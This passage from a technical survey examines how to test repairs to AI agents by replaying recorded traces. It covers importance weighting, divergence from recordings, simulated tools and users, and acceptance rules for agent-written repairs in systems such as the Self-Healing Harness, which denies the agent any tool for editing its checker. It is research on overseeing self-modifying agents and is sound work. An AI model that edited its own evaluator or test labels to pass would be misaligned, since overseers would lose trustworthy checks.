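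Their certificate comes in two forms. A claim about exactly what would have happened in one run needs an exact match, with the same random events in the runs from the original and restored states. A claim about success rates needs only a statistical match, meaning that the results of repeated runs from the two states differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The exact form may be impossible with a model that a company hosts remotely, since outsiders can't control all its randomness. Most tests of agent repairs would then need the statistical form, which takes many runs.

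Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate in the earlier replay methods they reviewed. One team had rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by repeating the recorded steps, but it checked only that the steps were the same, not the resulting state. The token example shows how the same steps can produce a different state. All of SymTrace's replayed beginnings matched the recordings exactly, but its check has a similar limit because it covers only recorded events and messages, not the state of the websites.

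### Noise and systematic shifts

Averaging more replays reduces random error. Suppose each replay's measured result differs from the true one by a constant error β plus independent random noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average over K replays is then β² + σ²/K, so more replays shrink the second term but not the first. If Wikipedia rejects every request today, for example, averaging twenty replays won't show how the agent would have done with a working service.

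In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how replay noise affects a method for training coding agents. The method returns to a point in a finished attempt, tries a different action and continues from there to the end. Training uses the difference between the two outcomes as a measure of how good the original action was. To imitate an unreliable replay, the researchers replaced the output of some replayed steps with output drawn at random from recorded reruns. They then measured how many tasks the trained agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues.

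| Replayed steps with altered output | One alternative per point | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Training without any replays gave 33.4%, so the method still helped at the highest noise level. Averaging two alternatives added 0.4 to 0.6 points, but it added 0.4 points even without noise, so little of the gain can come from cancelling the noise. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be chance. The altered outputs came from real reruns and shifted the average training signal by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when every replay is wrong in the same direction.

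Li and colleagues try to remove such shifts before training begins. They run each task's known solution three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order, and drop the task if the results disagree. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one source and 9.4% from another, often because a test depended on time zones or on the order in which Python listed the items of a set. They also install packages from a frozen copy of the package index. For tests that contact a website, they record the site's responses while the known solution runs and return them in later replays. If an agent tries a different solution and sends an unrecorded request, the system treats that as an error and excludes the task.

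## When the repaired agent does something the recording never saw

A repair works by changing what the agent does, but the trace holds results only for what the old agent did. Suppose a bank agent failed because it kept trying to close an account that still had a transaction pending. The candidate repair adds a rule to the prompt: look at the pending transactions before closing an account. With the rule in place, the replay goes like this:

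| Step | Recorded run | Repaired agent | Stored result for the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer | Looks up the customer | Customer found |
| 2 | Reads the balance | Reads the balance | $0 |
| 3 | Tries to close the account, and the bank refuses | Asks for the pending transactions | None |

The third step is the divergence, where the repaired agent does something the trace has no result for. The right next move depends on what the missing list contains. The agent should ask the customer to wait if the list contains a card payment that will clear tomorrow, or pass the case to a colleague if it contains a disputed charge. The bank's refusal suggests that something was pending, but doesn't show which of the two it was.

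Some divergences are harder to notice. Suppose a different repair makes a deposit go through that had failed in the recorded run, and the agent then reads the balance to confirm it. The trace has an answer to that request, but it comes from an account without the deposit. A replay system that looked up stored answers by the wording of the request would return the old balance, and the agent might repeat the deposit. So once the repaired agent has changed something that the old agent didn't, even requests that appear in the trace need new answers.

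### Estimating a new policy from old logs

News websites have a simpler version of this problem. A site's log shows whether a visitor clicked on the article she saw, but not whether she would have clicked on a different one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested a way around this at Yahoo. For a small share of visitors, Yahoo's front page picked its main article at random from a pool of about 20. To evaluate a new policy (a rule for choosing articles), their replay estimator goes through these visits in order:

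1. It gives the policy the visitor's details and the list of available articles.
2. If the policy picks the article that the visitor actually saw, the estimator keeps the visit and counts any click.
3. If the policy picks another article, the estimator discards the visit.
4. At the end, it divides the number of clicks by the number of visits it kept.

With K articles, every visit has a 1/K chance of a match, whoever the visitor is, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. With a pool of 20 articles, this discards 95% of the log. Li and colleagues still had enough data because they started with about 40 million events. On each of ten days, their estimate came close to the click rate the same policy achieved with live visitors.

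The method depends on the site having chosen articles at random. Suppose the site had shown sports articles only to sports fans, and the new policy shows them to everyone. The visits where both policies choose the same sports article would all come from fans, so the new policy would look better than it is. Li and colleagues note that the logging policy can pick some articles more often than others, as long as it picks at random, but correcting for the unequal chances wastes even more data.

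The estimator also assumes that one visit doesn't affect the next. Li and colleagues suspected that people click less on an article they have already seen, so they counted repeated views of the same article as one visit. An agent breaks this assumption at every step, because each action changes what it sees next. The recorded outcome therefore applies to the repaired agent only if its whole sequence of actions matches the recording. If it has a 90% chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of matching a full 20-step run and about a 0.5% chance of matching a 50-step run.

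Importance weighting is the standard way to extend the idea to many steps. Instead of keeping or discarding a run, it gives the run a weight:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything the agent had seen by then, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and repaired agents would take that action. If the old agent took an action with probability 0.2 and the repaired agent would take it with probability 0.6, that step triples the run's weight. The estimated success rate of the repaired agent over n recorded runs is then

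V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

where Rᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed. The randomness of the tools doesn't appear in the formula because it is the same for both agents and cancels out. The estimate is right on average, provided that the old agent had some chance of taking every action the repaired agent might take.

In practice, the weights multiply until a few runs dominate the total. Suppose each step has two possible actions. The old agent takes each half the time, and the repaired agent takes the first one 90% of the time. The average squared weight is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 for one step, and 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000, for twenty steps. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded runs by the average squared weight gives the number of fresh runs that would be equally informative, so 20,000 recorded runs would be about as informative as one fresh run. The loss is much smaller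 if the agents behave alike. If the old agent already took the first action 80% of the time, the average squared weight over twenty steps is only about 3.4.

For many repairs, the condition about the old agent's choices is a bigger problem than the weights. If the old agent never supplied the amount of a deposit, no recorded run shows what happens when an agent does. A repaired agent that always supplied it would give every recorded deposit run a weight of zero, so the estimated success rate would be zero however well the repair worked. Randomness in a language model's choices doesn't help much, because the model mostly varies among actions that were already likely, and a repair often has to introduce an unlikely one.

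### How soon a web agent leaves the recorded path

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured how quickly two runs separate after a single change. They were studying why a web agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tries to use page elements that don't exist. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on a live web page. Aghzal and colleagues deleted the valid action the agent had chosen at the first step, ran the agent again, and counted the two runs as agreeing at a step if both chose the same action.

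| Steps after the change | Pairs that chose the same action | Word overlap between the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the share of distinct words across the two pages that appear on both. Even one step after the change, the two runs were often on quite different pages.

These percentages describe what happens after a divergence, so they aren't comparable with the 90% in the earlier calculation, which assumes that both agents have the same history. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the next recorded result came from an action that the changed run didn't take. Most repairs would probably be less drastic than deleting the chosen action, which forces a different first step. Aghzal and colleagues also don't report reruns with the list left intact, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the live sites or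 randomness in the model. Still, the finding is a good reason not to keep feeding recorded results to an agent once its actions differ from the recording.

### Recording conditions instead of replies

Divergence matters much less if the recording captures conditions that the repaired system can't affect. Video players come close to this. A player downloads a video in short chunks and chooses a bitrate for each one. A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and the picture freezes if the player runs out of downloaded video. Given a recording of the network's speed, a simulator can calculate the result of any choice. In a simple version,

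bₜ₊₁ = max(0, bₜ − sₜ/cₜ) + T

where b is the number of seconds of video in the player's buffer, s the size of the next chunk, c the recorded speed and T the chunk's playing time.

Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds of video, the recorded download speed is 40 megabits per second, and each chunk plays for 4 seconds. At a bitrate of 60 megabits per second, the next chunk contains 240 megabits and takes 6 seconds to arrive, so the picture freezes for 1 second. At 15 megabits per second, the chunk arrives in 1.5 seconds and the buffer grows to 7.5 seconds. The replay can calculate both results from the recorded speed, even if the recording has no entry for either choice.

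*SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replay to test repairs to software controllers that choose bitrates over Starlink, a satellite internet service whose speed varies as satellites move. A language model proposes the repairs, though the controllers aren't language models themselves. When a new group of recordings shows too many long freezes, the model reads a summary of the failures and suggests a limited change, such as a more cautious setting for connections with frequent slow spells. SafeLink-Agent then replays the recordings with and without the repair.

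For controllers that follow fixed rules, SafeLink-Agent accepts a patch only if it reduces freezing, leaves no more than 1% of the new sessions with over 10 seconds of freezing, and lowers the viewing-quality score by no more than 8%. It also replays a set of protected recordings, on which the score may fall by no more than 2% and the limits on extra freezing are similarly tight.

| Controller and version | Sessions with over 10 seconds of freezing | Quality loss on new recordings | Quality loss on protected recordings |
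|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC, original | 2.60% | 0% | 0% |
| RobustMPC, cautious everywhere | 0.23% | 2.35% | 0.60% |
| RobustMPC, SafeLink-Agent | 0.40% | 1.68% | 0% |
| BOLA, original | 0.63% | 0% | 0% |
| BOLA, cautious everywhere | 0.23% | 7.84% | 8.05% |
| BOLA, SafeLink-Agent | 0.40% | 1.24% | 0% |

The original RobustMPC had long freezes in 45 of 1,734 sessions, compared with 4 and 7 for the two alternatives, so both clearly improve on the original but differ little from each other. The patches apply only to certain kinds of connection, and the controllers presumably kept their old settings on the rest, so the absence of any loss on the protected recordings is not very surprising. For three controllers based on neural networks, SafeLink-Agent added a safety layer that lowers risky bitrates, and the average share of sessions with long freezes fell from 39.01% to 9.79%.

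Xie and colleagues also tried replacing the full replay with a quick test on a few recordings. A RobustMPC patch passed the quick test on all four groups of connections but failed the full replay on two of them, because 2.6% of the sessions still had long freezes.

All these results come from replay, so they depend on the assumption that the network speed would have been the same whatever the player downloaded. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) found in *CausalSim* that this assumption can be badly wrong. They used data from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns viewers to different bitrate controllers at random. With over 230,000 sessions, each group should have had similar network connections, but the recorded speeds differed between groups. One reason is that a connection takes time to reach full speed, so a controller that downloads small chunks may record a slower network than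 one that downloads large chunks. A new controller tested on the recording is therefore tested on network speeds that partly reflect the old controller's choices.

When a repaired agent does something the recording doesn't contain, a replay can make a good repair look bad, or a bad one look good. Alomar and colleagues changed two settings of BOLA1, a controller whose video had been freezing more than that of a rival, BBA. A standard replay predicted that the new version would freeze 1.34 times as much as BBA. In live use, it froze about 0.7 times as much, so a developer who relied on the replay would have rejected a good repair.

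CausalSim, their alternative, treats the recorded speed mₜ as the result of both the controller's choice aₜ and a hidden network condition uₜ:

mₜ = F(aₜ, uₜ)

In the simplest case, F multiplies a number for the choice by a number for the network. Suppose sessions with small chunks average 20 megabits per second and those with large chunks average 25. Because viewers were assigned at random, the hidden conditions should be the same on average, so the difference must come from the chunks. A session recorded at 16 megabits per second with small chunks would then have averaged about 20 with large ones. CausalSim uses neural networks to learn a more flexible version of this correction. Its predictions of how much the video would freeze under a controller were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the standard replay.

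SafeLink-Agent's recordings come from a set of network measurements, apparently not from earlier video sessions, so they may not be shaped by a previous controller's choices. But a player that downloads small chunks could still fail to reach the measured speed, and only a live test would show how much this matters.

Agents are further from the ideal than video players. A bank's refund policy stays the same whatever the agent does, but a customer's next message depends on the agent's last one. CausalSim's correction is also hard to apply to agents. It needs recordings from several decision policies assigned at random, and it assumes that the system's choices don't affect the hidden conditions. A bank agent's actions are often meant to change a customer's account, which can be one of those conditions.

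### What to do at the divergence

The easiest remedy is to stop the replay and report that the trace doesn't cover the agent's new action. This works reasonably well for protected cases, because a repaired agent that repeats a recorded success action for action has done no harm there. But it rarely shows whether the repair fixed the target case, where the agent should depart from the recording. The replays that finish also tend to be those the repair changed least, so their pass rate is poor evidence about the rest. A developer who stops at divergence should count unfinished replays as unknown, not as passes.

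Alternatively, the replay can continue in a live copy of the environment, isolated from real customers. In the example, a copy of the bank's database would return an actual list of pending transactions. This gives the best evidence when the developer controls the tools and data, but the copy has to start in the right state, and a restored state can easily be subtly wrong, as with Liu and Lu's login tokens. It is also the most work, because someone has to build the copy and keep it up to date, and every test needs new model calls. Outside services such as card networks may not offer a copy at all.

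The third option is to have a language model invent the missing tool results. This is much easier to set up, but the invented results may be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. The researchers gave seven models the current state, the call and the tool's source code, and asked for the tool's reply and any changes to the state. They compared the answers with what the code did.

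When a call left the state unchanged, every model predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97% of the time. When the call did change something, accuracy fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 had these results:

| Number of changes to the state | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

The gap between the last two columns is worrying because an agent could receive a perfect confirmation of a deposit from a simulator that had recorded the deposit wrongly, and nobody would notice until a later step. The test was strict in some ways, since some tools store values such as the current time, which a model can't always predict, and the models ran without extended reasoning. It was generous in others, since the models had the source code and the true state, which a simulator standing in for another company's service would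 not have. Liu and colleagues also corrected the state before every call, whereas in a real run each mistake would carry over to the next.

The results look better when the simulator only has to support a verdict on the whole task. *Gecko* (2026) compares how well a model judges runs with real and simulated tools on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both conditions, so simulation made it miss more successes but not accept more failures. Missing a success is the safer error when testing a repair, though the judge still accepted one failure in eight.

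Errors also add up over a run. In *SynthTools* (2025), a language-model judge rated 86% of simulated tool responses as correct. If errors were independent, a run with five calls would contain at least one wrong response more than half the time. The calls were stress tests, so accuracy may be higher on ordinary ones. However, *SynthTools* also generates the tools, so the figure doesn't measure how well simulated responses match those of a real service.

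Existing traces can be used to improve a simulator and to check it before it is used. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes simulated tools written as code from observations of how the real tools behave. To test 14 of them, which imitate the workplace app Lark, the researchers took 50 real interactions, half of them failures. For each one, they reconstructed the state before the call, loaded it into the simulator and compared the simulated response with the recorded one. On two measures of text similarity, these tools scored roughly three times as high as a simulator given only the documentation, which tended to return generic errors instead of Lark's specific codes. This difference could matter a great deal when testing a repair, because many repairs change how an agent reacts to an error.

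The failed run never opened the pending list, so even a perfect simulator of the bank's software couldn't reproduce what was on it. A developer can run the test several times with different lists, including one with a card payment, one with a disputed charge and an empty one. This tests whether the repaired agent handles each one, which may be more useful than knowing what would have happened on that one day.

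### Simulated customers

Many agents also need to talk to a user, and a copy of the bank's database can't supply the customer's replies. Benchmarks such as τ-bench use a language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. The models tested as raters also often gave the agent higher scores than people did.

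These differences could make a repair look better than it is. Suppose the repaired bank agent should ask for the amount of a check when the customer leaves it out. A simulated customer who always gives the amount in the first message would never test that behaviour. Comparing the old and repaired agents with the same simulated customer removes some of this bias, unless the repair changes how the agent deals with confused or impatient people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used one agent model on τ-bench, reports that measured performance also depends on which model plays the user.

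Simulated users also break their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well the simulated user sticks to its assigned role on τ-bench tasks, separately from the agent's performance. The user violated its role in nearly a quarter of the successful runs. If a simulated customer reveals an account detail too early, the agent may pass without doing the part of the task that the repair was meant to fix. Developers therefore need to read the customer's side of the conversation in passing runs as well as failed ones.

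## Deciding whether to accept a repair

After a replay, the developer applies the acceptance rule to the results and either keeps the repair or drops it.

An acceptance rule has to require improvement on the target cases and no regression on the protected ones. Suppose the bank wants its agent to stop trying to close accounts that have pending transactions. One candidate repair tells the agent to pass every closure request to a human colleague. A rule that checked only the target cases would accept this repair, even though the agent would stop handling the ordinary closures it used to get right. Another candidate rewords the agent's greeting, which repairs nothing but would be accepted if the rule checked only the protected cases, since it breaks none of them.

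The limit on regression usually needs to be the tighter of the two, because working sessions outnumber failing ones. Suppose 5% of sessions run into a fault. A repair raises the success rate in those sessions by 40 percentage points but lowers it by 3 points in all the others. The overall change in percentage points is

0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 3 = −0.85

so the bank ends up slightly worse off with a repair that works. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes a rule with a separate condition for this. It requires enough gain on failed tasks and a controlled change on the tasks the agent already handled, and also a positive lower bound on the overall gain. In other words, even a cautious estimate of the total effect has to come out above zero.

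### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent writes its own repairs but doesn't decide which ones stay. Each repair is a short rule in plain language, such as an instruction to verify a file path before deleting anything. The agent keeps its rules in files and looks them up as it works. A separate program tests each new rule, and the agent has no tool for editing that program or its stored cases.

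The harness scores every turn of a session from 0 to 1 for task completion and coherence, mostly with a language model as judge. If a score stalls or drops, the harness also checks whether the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right arguments. When those checks confirm a failure, the harness stores the session and posts a notice, and the agent can write a rule in response. The rule takes effect at once, because a test has to run with the rule in force, so an untested rule can already influence live work. It becomes permanent only if it passes this test:

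1. The harness picks at most three stored failures of the kind that prompted the rule, and at most two protected cases.
2. It replays each case with the new rule added to the rules already in force, and scores it again.
3. For each case i and metric j, it calculates the change Δⱼ(i), which is the new score minus the recorded one.
4. It rejects the rule if any metric of any case has dropped by 0.05 or more. This includes the failure cases, so a rule can't improve the tool arguments in a failed session by making the session incoherent.
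5. Otherwise, it accepts the rule if the target metric has risen by at least 0.05 on at least one failure case.

In symbols, the harness accepts a rule if

Δ_target(i) ≥ 0.05 for some failure case i, and Δⱼ(i) > −0.05 for every case i and metric j.

Here is how two candidates would fare, with one target case and one protected case each:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Target case | 0.40 → 0.70 (+0.30) | 0.40 → 0.48 (+0.08) |
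| Protected case | 1.00 → 0.90 (−0.10) | 0.80 → 0.77 (−0.03) |
| Decision | Rejected | Accepted |

Candidate A gains nearly four times as much as B but is still rejected, because no gain can offset a drop of 0.05 or more. This rule is a reasonable default for an agent in service, where the customers who lose from a repair usually aren't the ones who gain. However, a developer who sees only the decisions will never learn how large A's gain was. A narrower version of A, applied only to sessions like the target case, might have kept most of the gain without the drop.

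The protected cases are a weaker check than the formula suggests, because the harness stores only sessions in which something went wrong. The protected cases are therefore the parts of failed sessions that went well. For example, the harness may store a session because the agent gave a tool the wrong arguments, and then protect that session's high coherence score. The harness also doesn't rank protected cases by how likely the new rule is to affect them, so it may test a rule about refunds on two sessions about seat changes.

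The recorded scores come from the original session, but the replay includes every rule accepted since then. A harmless candidate can therefore fail because of damage an earlier rule did, and a useless one can get credit for an earlier rule's gain.

### How often a working repair does damage

Tayebati and colleagues tested the harness in 16 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair using the harness and the other not. Each pair used one of four models on one of four task sets: AppWorld (168 tasks), Terminal-Bench (10 command-line tasks), and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench (50 and 114 tasks). The agent attempted every task four times.

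Across the 16 runs with the harness, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The harness accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay decided 803 of these cases:

| Result of the replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Target improved, no regression found | 420 | Accepted |
| Target improved, protected behaviour got worse | 211 | Rejected |
| Target didn't improve | 172 | Rejected |

Tayebati and colleagues emphasise that 211 of the 383 rejected repairs, or 55%, fixed their target but damaged something else. A developer may find it more useful to know that one in three of the 631 repairs that improved their target on replay also did measurable damage. Some of the damage was severe, including a fall of 0.60 in a task-completion score.

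The true share could be higher, since checking two protected cases can't reveal much of what a rule breaks. It could also be lower, because some of the drops may be due to chance or to earlier rules. Tayebati and colleagues compared each case's new score with an old one only once, and they didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same decision. Even if half of the 211 were false alarms, about one in six working repairs would still have done harm, which is too many to rely on a test that checks only the target.

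### When the harness couldn't replay

Replay didn't settle the other 1,503 rules, about two thirds of the total. The harness tested these in a forward trial, which keeps each rule in force for the next three sessions and counts how many show the same failure. The harness accepts the rule if the failure stops or if the share of sessions with the failure falls by at least 0.05.

This is a much weaker test. The three sessions involve different tasks from the one that originally failed, so they may be easier. If the harness has no earlier record of the failure, it defaults to an earlier failure rate of 100% and then rejects a rule only if all three new sessions fail. A useless rule against a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would pass seven times out of eight. The trial also has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage.

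The trial filters out little, as Terminal-Bench shows. The harness accepted all 70 rules the agents proposed there. Replay wasn't available, because testing a rule would have meant rebuilding and rerunning the whole environment. On the airline tasks, replays did run, but a mistake in the settings stopped many of them before they reached the behaviour in question. Tayebati and colleagues had set the limit on a replay's length in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages.

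### Effect on the agents' work

The agents did a little better with the harness. Their average task-completion score, which gives partial credit, rose in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146. The share of tasks they completed on all four attempts rose in 12 pairs and stayed the same in 4.

Only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero, because most of the gains are too small or come from too few tasks. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, with an interval for the gain of 0.006 to 0.040. On the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, it rose by 0.032, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.061. The largest gain, 0.146, came from the ten tasks of Terminal-Bench and has an interval from −0.28 to +0.52. The score rose in all 16 pairs, which is stronger evidence than most of the individual gains, although the pairs share tasks and so aren't independent.

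The harness was expensive for what it achieved. The agents' own work cost $177 without it and $211 with it, and writing repairs cost another $93, bringing the total to 1.72 times the original cost. Tayebati and colleagues report that runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, and in one set of retail runs the time per attempt rose nearly ninefold, from 20 to 175 seconds. Most of the extra time went on scoring each turn before the agent could continue. The delay would matter more in a service with waiting customers.

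None of this shows that the acceptance rule caused the gains. The agents with the harness also received notices about their mistakes while they worked, and they often took more turns. Settling the question would require a comparison with a harness that accepts every proposed rule immediately but is otherwise identical. Tayebati and colleagues designed this experiment but didn't run it. They point out that data on the 211 rejected rules can't replace this experiment. If the harness had kept an early bad rule, the agent would have met different failures afterwards and written different rules. Some of the 211 might also have been harmless in live use.

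HarnessFix comes closest to this comparison. Chen and colleagues ran their repair system with and without its acceptance check and measured the percentage of new tasks that the repaired agent completed, averaged over three runs. GAIA, in the first column, is a set of research questions that require tools.

| Harness | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
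| Original | 43.3 | 45.3 | 36.7 | 17.6 |
| Repaired without the check | 55.6 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 24.5 |
| Repaired with the check | 61.7 | 57.3 | 43.0 | 26.5 |

The check improved results on every benchmark by 2.0 to 6.1 points. But unchecked repairs still achieved about two thirds of the full gain on GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, about two fifths on AppWorld and over three quarters on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench test set has only 34 tasks, so a difference of 2.0 points is less than one task per run. The version without the check dropped both parts of the rule at once, so we can't tell how much the protected cases contributed.

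HarnessFix also has safeguards that apply before the check. It repairs only flaws that recur across several failed runs. For each flaw, it writes a specification that lists which files the patch may change and which it may not, such as the benchmark's data and test labels. When Chen and colleagues let the model edit the harness freely instead of choosing from their set of repair types, the score on GAIA fell to 50.6, below the 55.6 of the version without an acceptance check. Free editing also scored lower than that version on the other three benchmarks. Limiting what a system can propose may therefore matter more than testing its proposals, at least when the repairs are changes to code.

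### What other rules require

HarnessFix tests its patches on tasks that it didn't use for diagnosis. Other systems make different choices, partly because they repair different things. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a system that repairs the harness of an agent that trains language models. In *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) repair a commercial search assistant by changing its written guidelines for looking up and selecting items from a catalogue. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use batches of training tasks to improve a harness before its release.

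| System | Required improvement | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | At least 0.05 on one of up to three failures | Less than 0.05 on every metric of every replayed case |
| HarnessFix | A target improvement on held-out tasks | A limit on failures among tasks the original harness solved |
| Sage-Evolve | At least 0.1 in the share of correct decisions on the repair set | At most 0.02 in the share of correct decisions on the regression set |
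| Search assistant | More wins than losses on every target query | At most 2% losses on queries that used to work, and 0.3 to 0.5 points on accuracy measures |
| AutoSaddler | A higher average on the training batch | No separate limit |

A patch tested only on the original failure may fix that session but no similar ones. HarnessFix addresses this with held-out tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues used 100 tasks to find flaws, 50 to decide which patches to accept and another 100 to measure the result. The last group is necessary because a system that tries many patches on the same 50 tasks will eventually find some that happen to suit those tasks. A bank with only one recorded case of a rare failure can't make this split and has to test on that case.

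The rules also differ in whether gains can offset losses elsewhere. Sage-Evolve counts correct decisions over a whole set. If its regression set held 100 decisions, a patch that broke five and corrected four others would lower the score by 0.01 and pass, whereas the Self-Healing Harness would reject a patch for one clear drop. With fewer than 50 decisions, a net loss of even one exceeds the 0.02 limit, so Sage-Evolve would reject the patch.

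AutoSaddler gives more weight to average performance. If a patch fixes three tasks in a batch and breaks two, AutoSaddler counts it as an improvement and scores it on a separate development set. It finally returns the harness with the best development score. It records which tasks got worse and why, and uses those notes to write later patches, but individual regressions don't block a patch. With this rule, it gained 9.0 to 10.0 points on three benchmarks. The rule is better suited to a harness that nobody depends on yet, where only the final version matters, than to a bank's live agent, where customers would notice the two broken tasks.

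Sage-Evolve avoids many of the problems with divergence by replaying single decisions. It gives the repaired agent the information from a logged decision and checks the new choice against a fixed specification, without continuing to the next step. The test is repeatable and takes little compute, but it can't detect when a decision that looks good causes problems later. Each patch may change only one part of the harness, such as a prompt or a tool interface, and no patch may change the evaluator. If several patches pass, the system applies the one with the best score.

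### Three matched runs per query

Zhou and colleagues' rule is the most demanding of these for target queries. Their system runs each target query with both the current and the patched guidelines, up to three times. Each pair of runs uses the same random seed, which removes some of the random variation between them. A language model then compares the two results and labels the patched version a win, a loss or uncertain.

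Each target query must pass separately, with more wins than losses and at most one uncertain result. Two wins and a loss pass, but a win, a loss and an uncertain result fail, as do one win and two uncertain results. A patch therefore fails if it greatly improves results for one target query but slightly harms them for another.

Protected cases come in two groups. The first consists of queries that the current version handled well, and the patched version may lose at most 2% of the comparisons on these queries overall. The second is a fixed set of 545 queries with known answers. On this set, precision (the share of returned items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that the search returned) may each fall by at most 0.5 percentage points, and F1, which combines the two, by at most 0.3 points.

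Each limit also has a looser version that applies to each seed separately, so that two good runs can't offset a bad one. Suppose a patch loses 0%, 0% and 6% of the comparisons under the three seeds. The average is 2%, which meets the overall limit, but the patch still fails because no seed may exceed 4%.

These tests are possible partly because search is easier to replay than banking. The system runs both versions against a frozen copy of the catalogue, so it can answer any new search that a patched guideline produces.

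### What a strict rule costs

In 31 days of use, Zhou and colleagues' system tested 83 patches and applied 45 of them. Nine overnight batches took a median of 2.2 hours and used an average of 30.8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. No one approved the patches individually, and upkeep took about 0.7 hours of staff time a week. In a 14-day comparison with real users, the system got 3.17% more clicks and had 38.9% fewer bad results in an audited sample. The comparison covered the whole system, including a new way of checking the catalogue before each search, so it is weak evidence about the acceptance rule on its own.

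A strict acceptance rule can also stop improvement. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness that writes programs to check agents' work, and reports 32 rounds of proposed changes to that harness. On the main benchmarks, the acceptance rules let through only two changes, in rounds 3 and 4. A model proposed the changes in 12 of the rounds and the researchers designed the rest, and the rules rejected later changes from both. The harness may have had little left to gain, or the rules may have rejected useful changes, and the number of accepted changes isn't enough to tell which.

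Two of the later changes did go into use, but each on only one benchmark. This is a sensible alternative to rejecting a change outright. If a new instruction makes the bank's agent better with business accounts but worse with personal ones, the bank can apply the instruction only to business accounts and test it there again.

An acceptance decision also holds only for the model used in the test. Chen and colleagues repaired the GAIA harness with GPT-5 mini as the agent's model, and GPT-5 mini gained 18.4 points. Four other models gained 5.5 to 9.5 points in the same repaired harness, but each gained 14.5 to 17.7 points when the repairs were made with that model. A developer who switches models should therefore run the acceptance tests again.

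### Repairs that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the bank's agent has learned to complete any unfinished deposit before closing an account. After a different failure, it gets a second rule to accept no more deposits once a customer has asked to close an account. Each rule is reasonable and could pass its own tests. But when a customer hands over a $25 check and asks to close the account, the first rule requires the agent to make the deposit and the second forbids it.

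The Self-Healing Harness tests each new rule together with those already in force, so it could catch this conflict, but only if a stored case involves both a deposit and a closure and is one of the five cases at most that the harness picks. The number of possible conflicts also grows much faster than the number of rules. Thirteen rules form 78 pairs, and 70 rules form 2,415.

One of Tayebati and colleagues' runs had about that many rules. They compared the agent with and without the harness on the same tasks and divided the run into quarters. This was the result for GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld:

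| Quarter of the run | Advantage with the harness |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

Over the run, the average number of active rules rose from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the fourth. The text the agent read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the amount without the harness. By the end, an agent with 70 individually accepted rules was doing slightly worse than an agent with none.

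Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have given conflicting instructions, or that the growing amount of text may have drawn the model's attention away from the task. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The number of rules alone can't explain Luna's trend, because GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on the same tasks and kept its advantage in every quarter. They had quarterly figures for only five runs, and among five trends, one as strong as Luna's would appear by chance about one time in ten.

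The way the harness displays its rules may add to the problem. While a rule is on trial, the agent sees it in full whenever it opens the relevant file. After the rule is accepted, the agent has to search within the file, and the search returns only the eight active rules that match best. A rule can therefore pass its test and later not be shown in the situation it was written for.

The harness does have a safeguard against accumulated damage. It replays its whole store of cases with all active rules in force and reports a failure if any metric of any case has dropped by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why this retest couldn't register Luna's decline:

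- **The store holds only recorded failures.** The decline appeared across the full stream of tasks, most of which the retest never runs.
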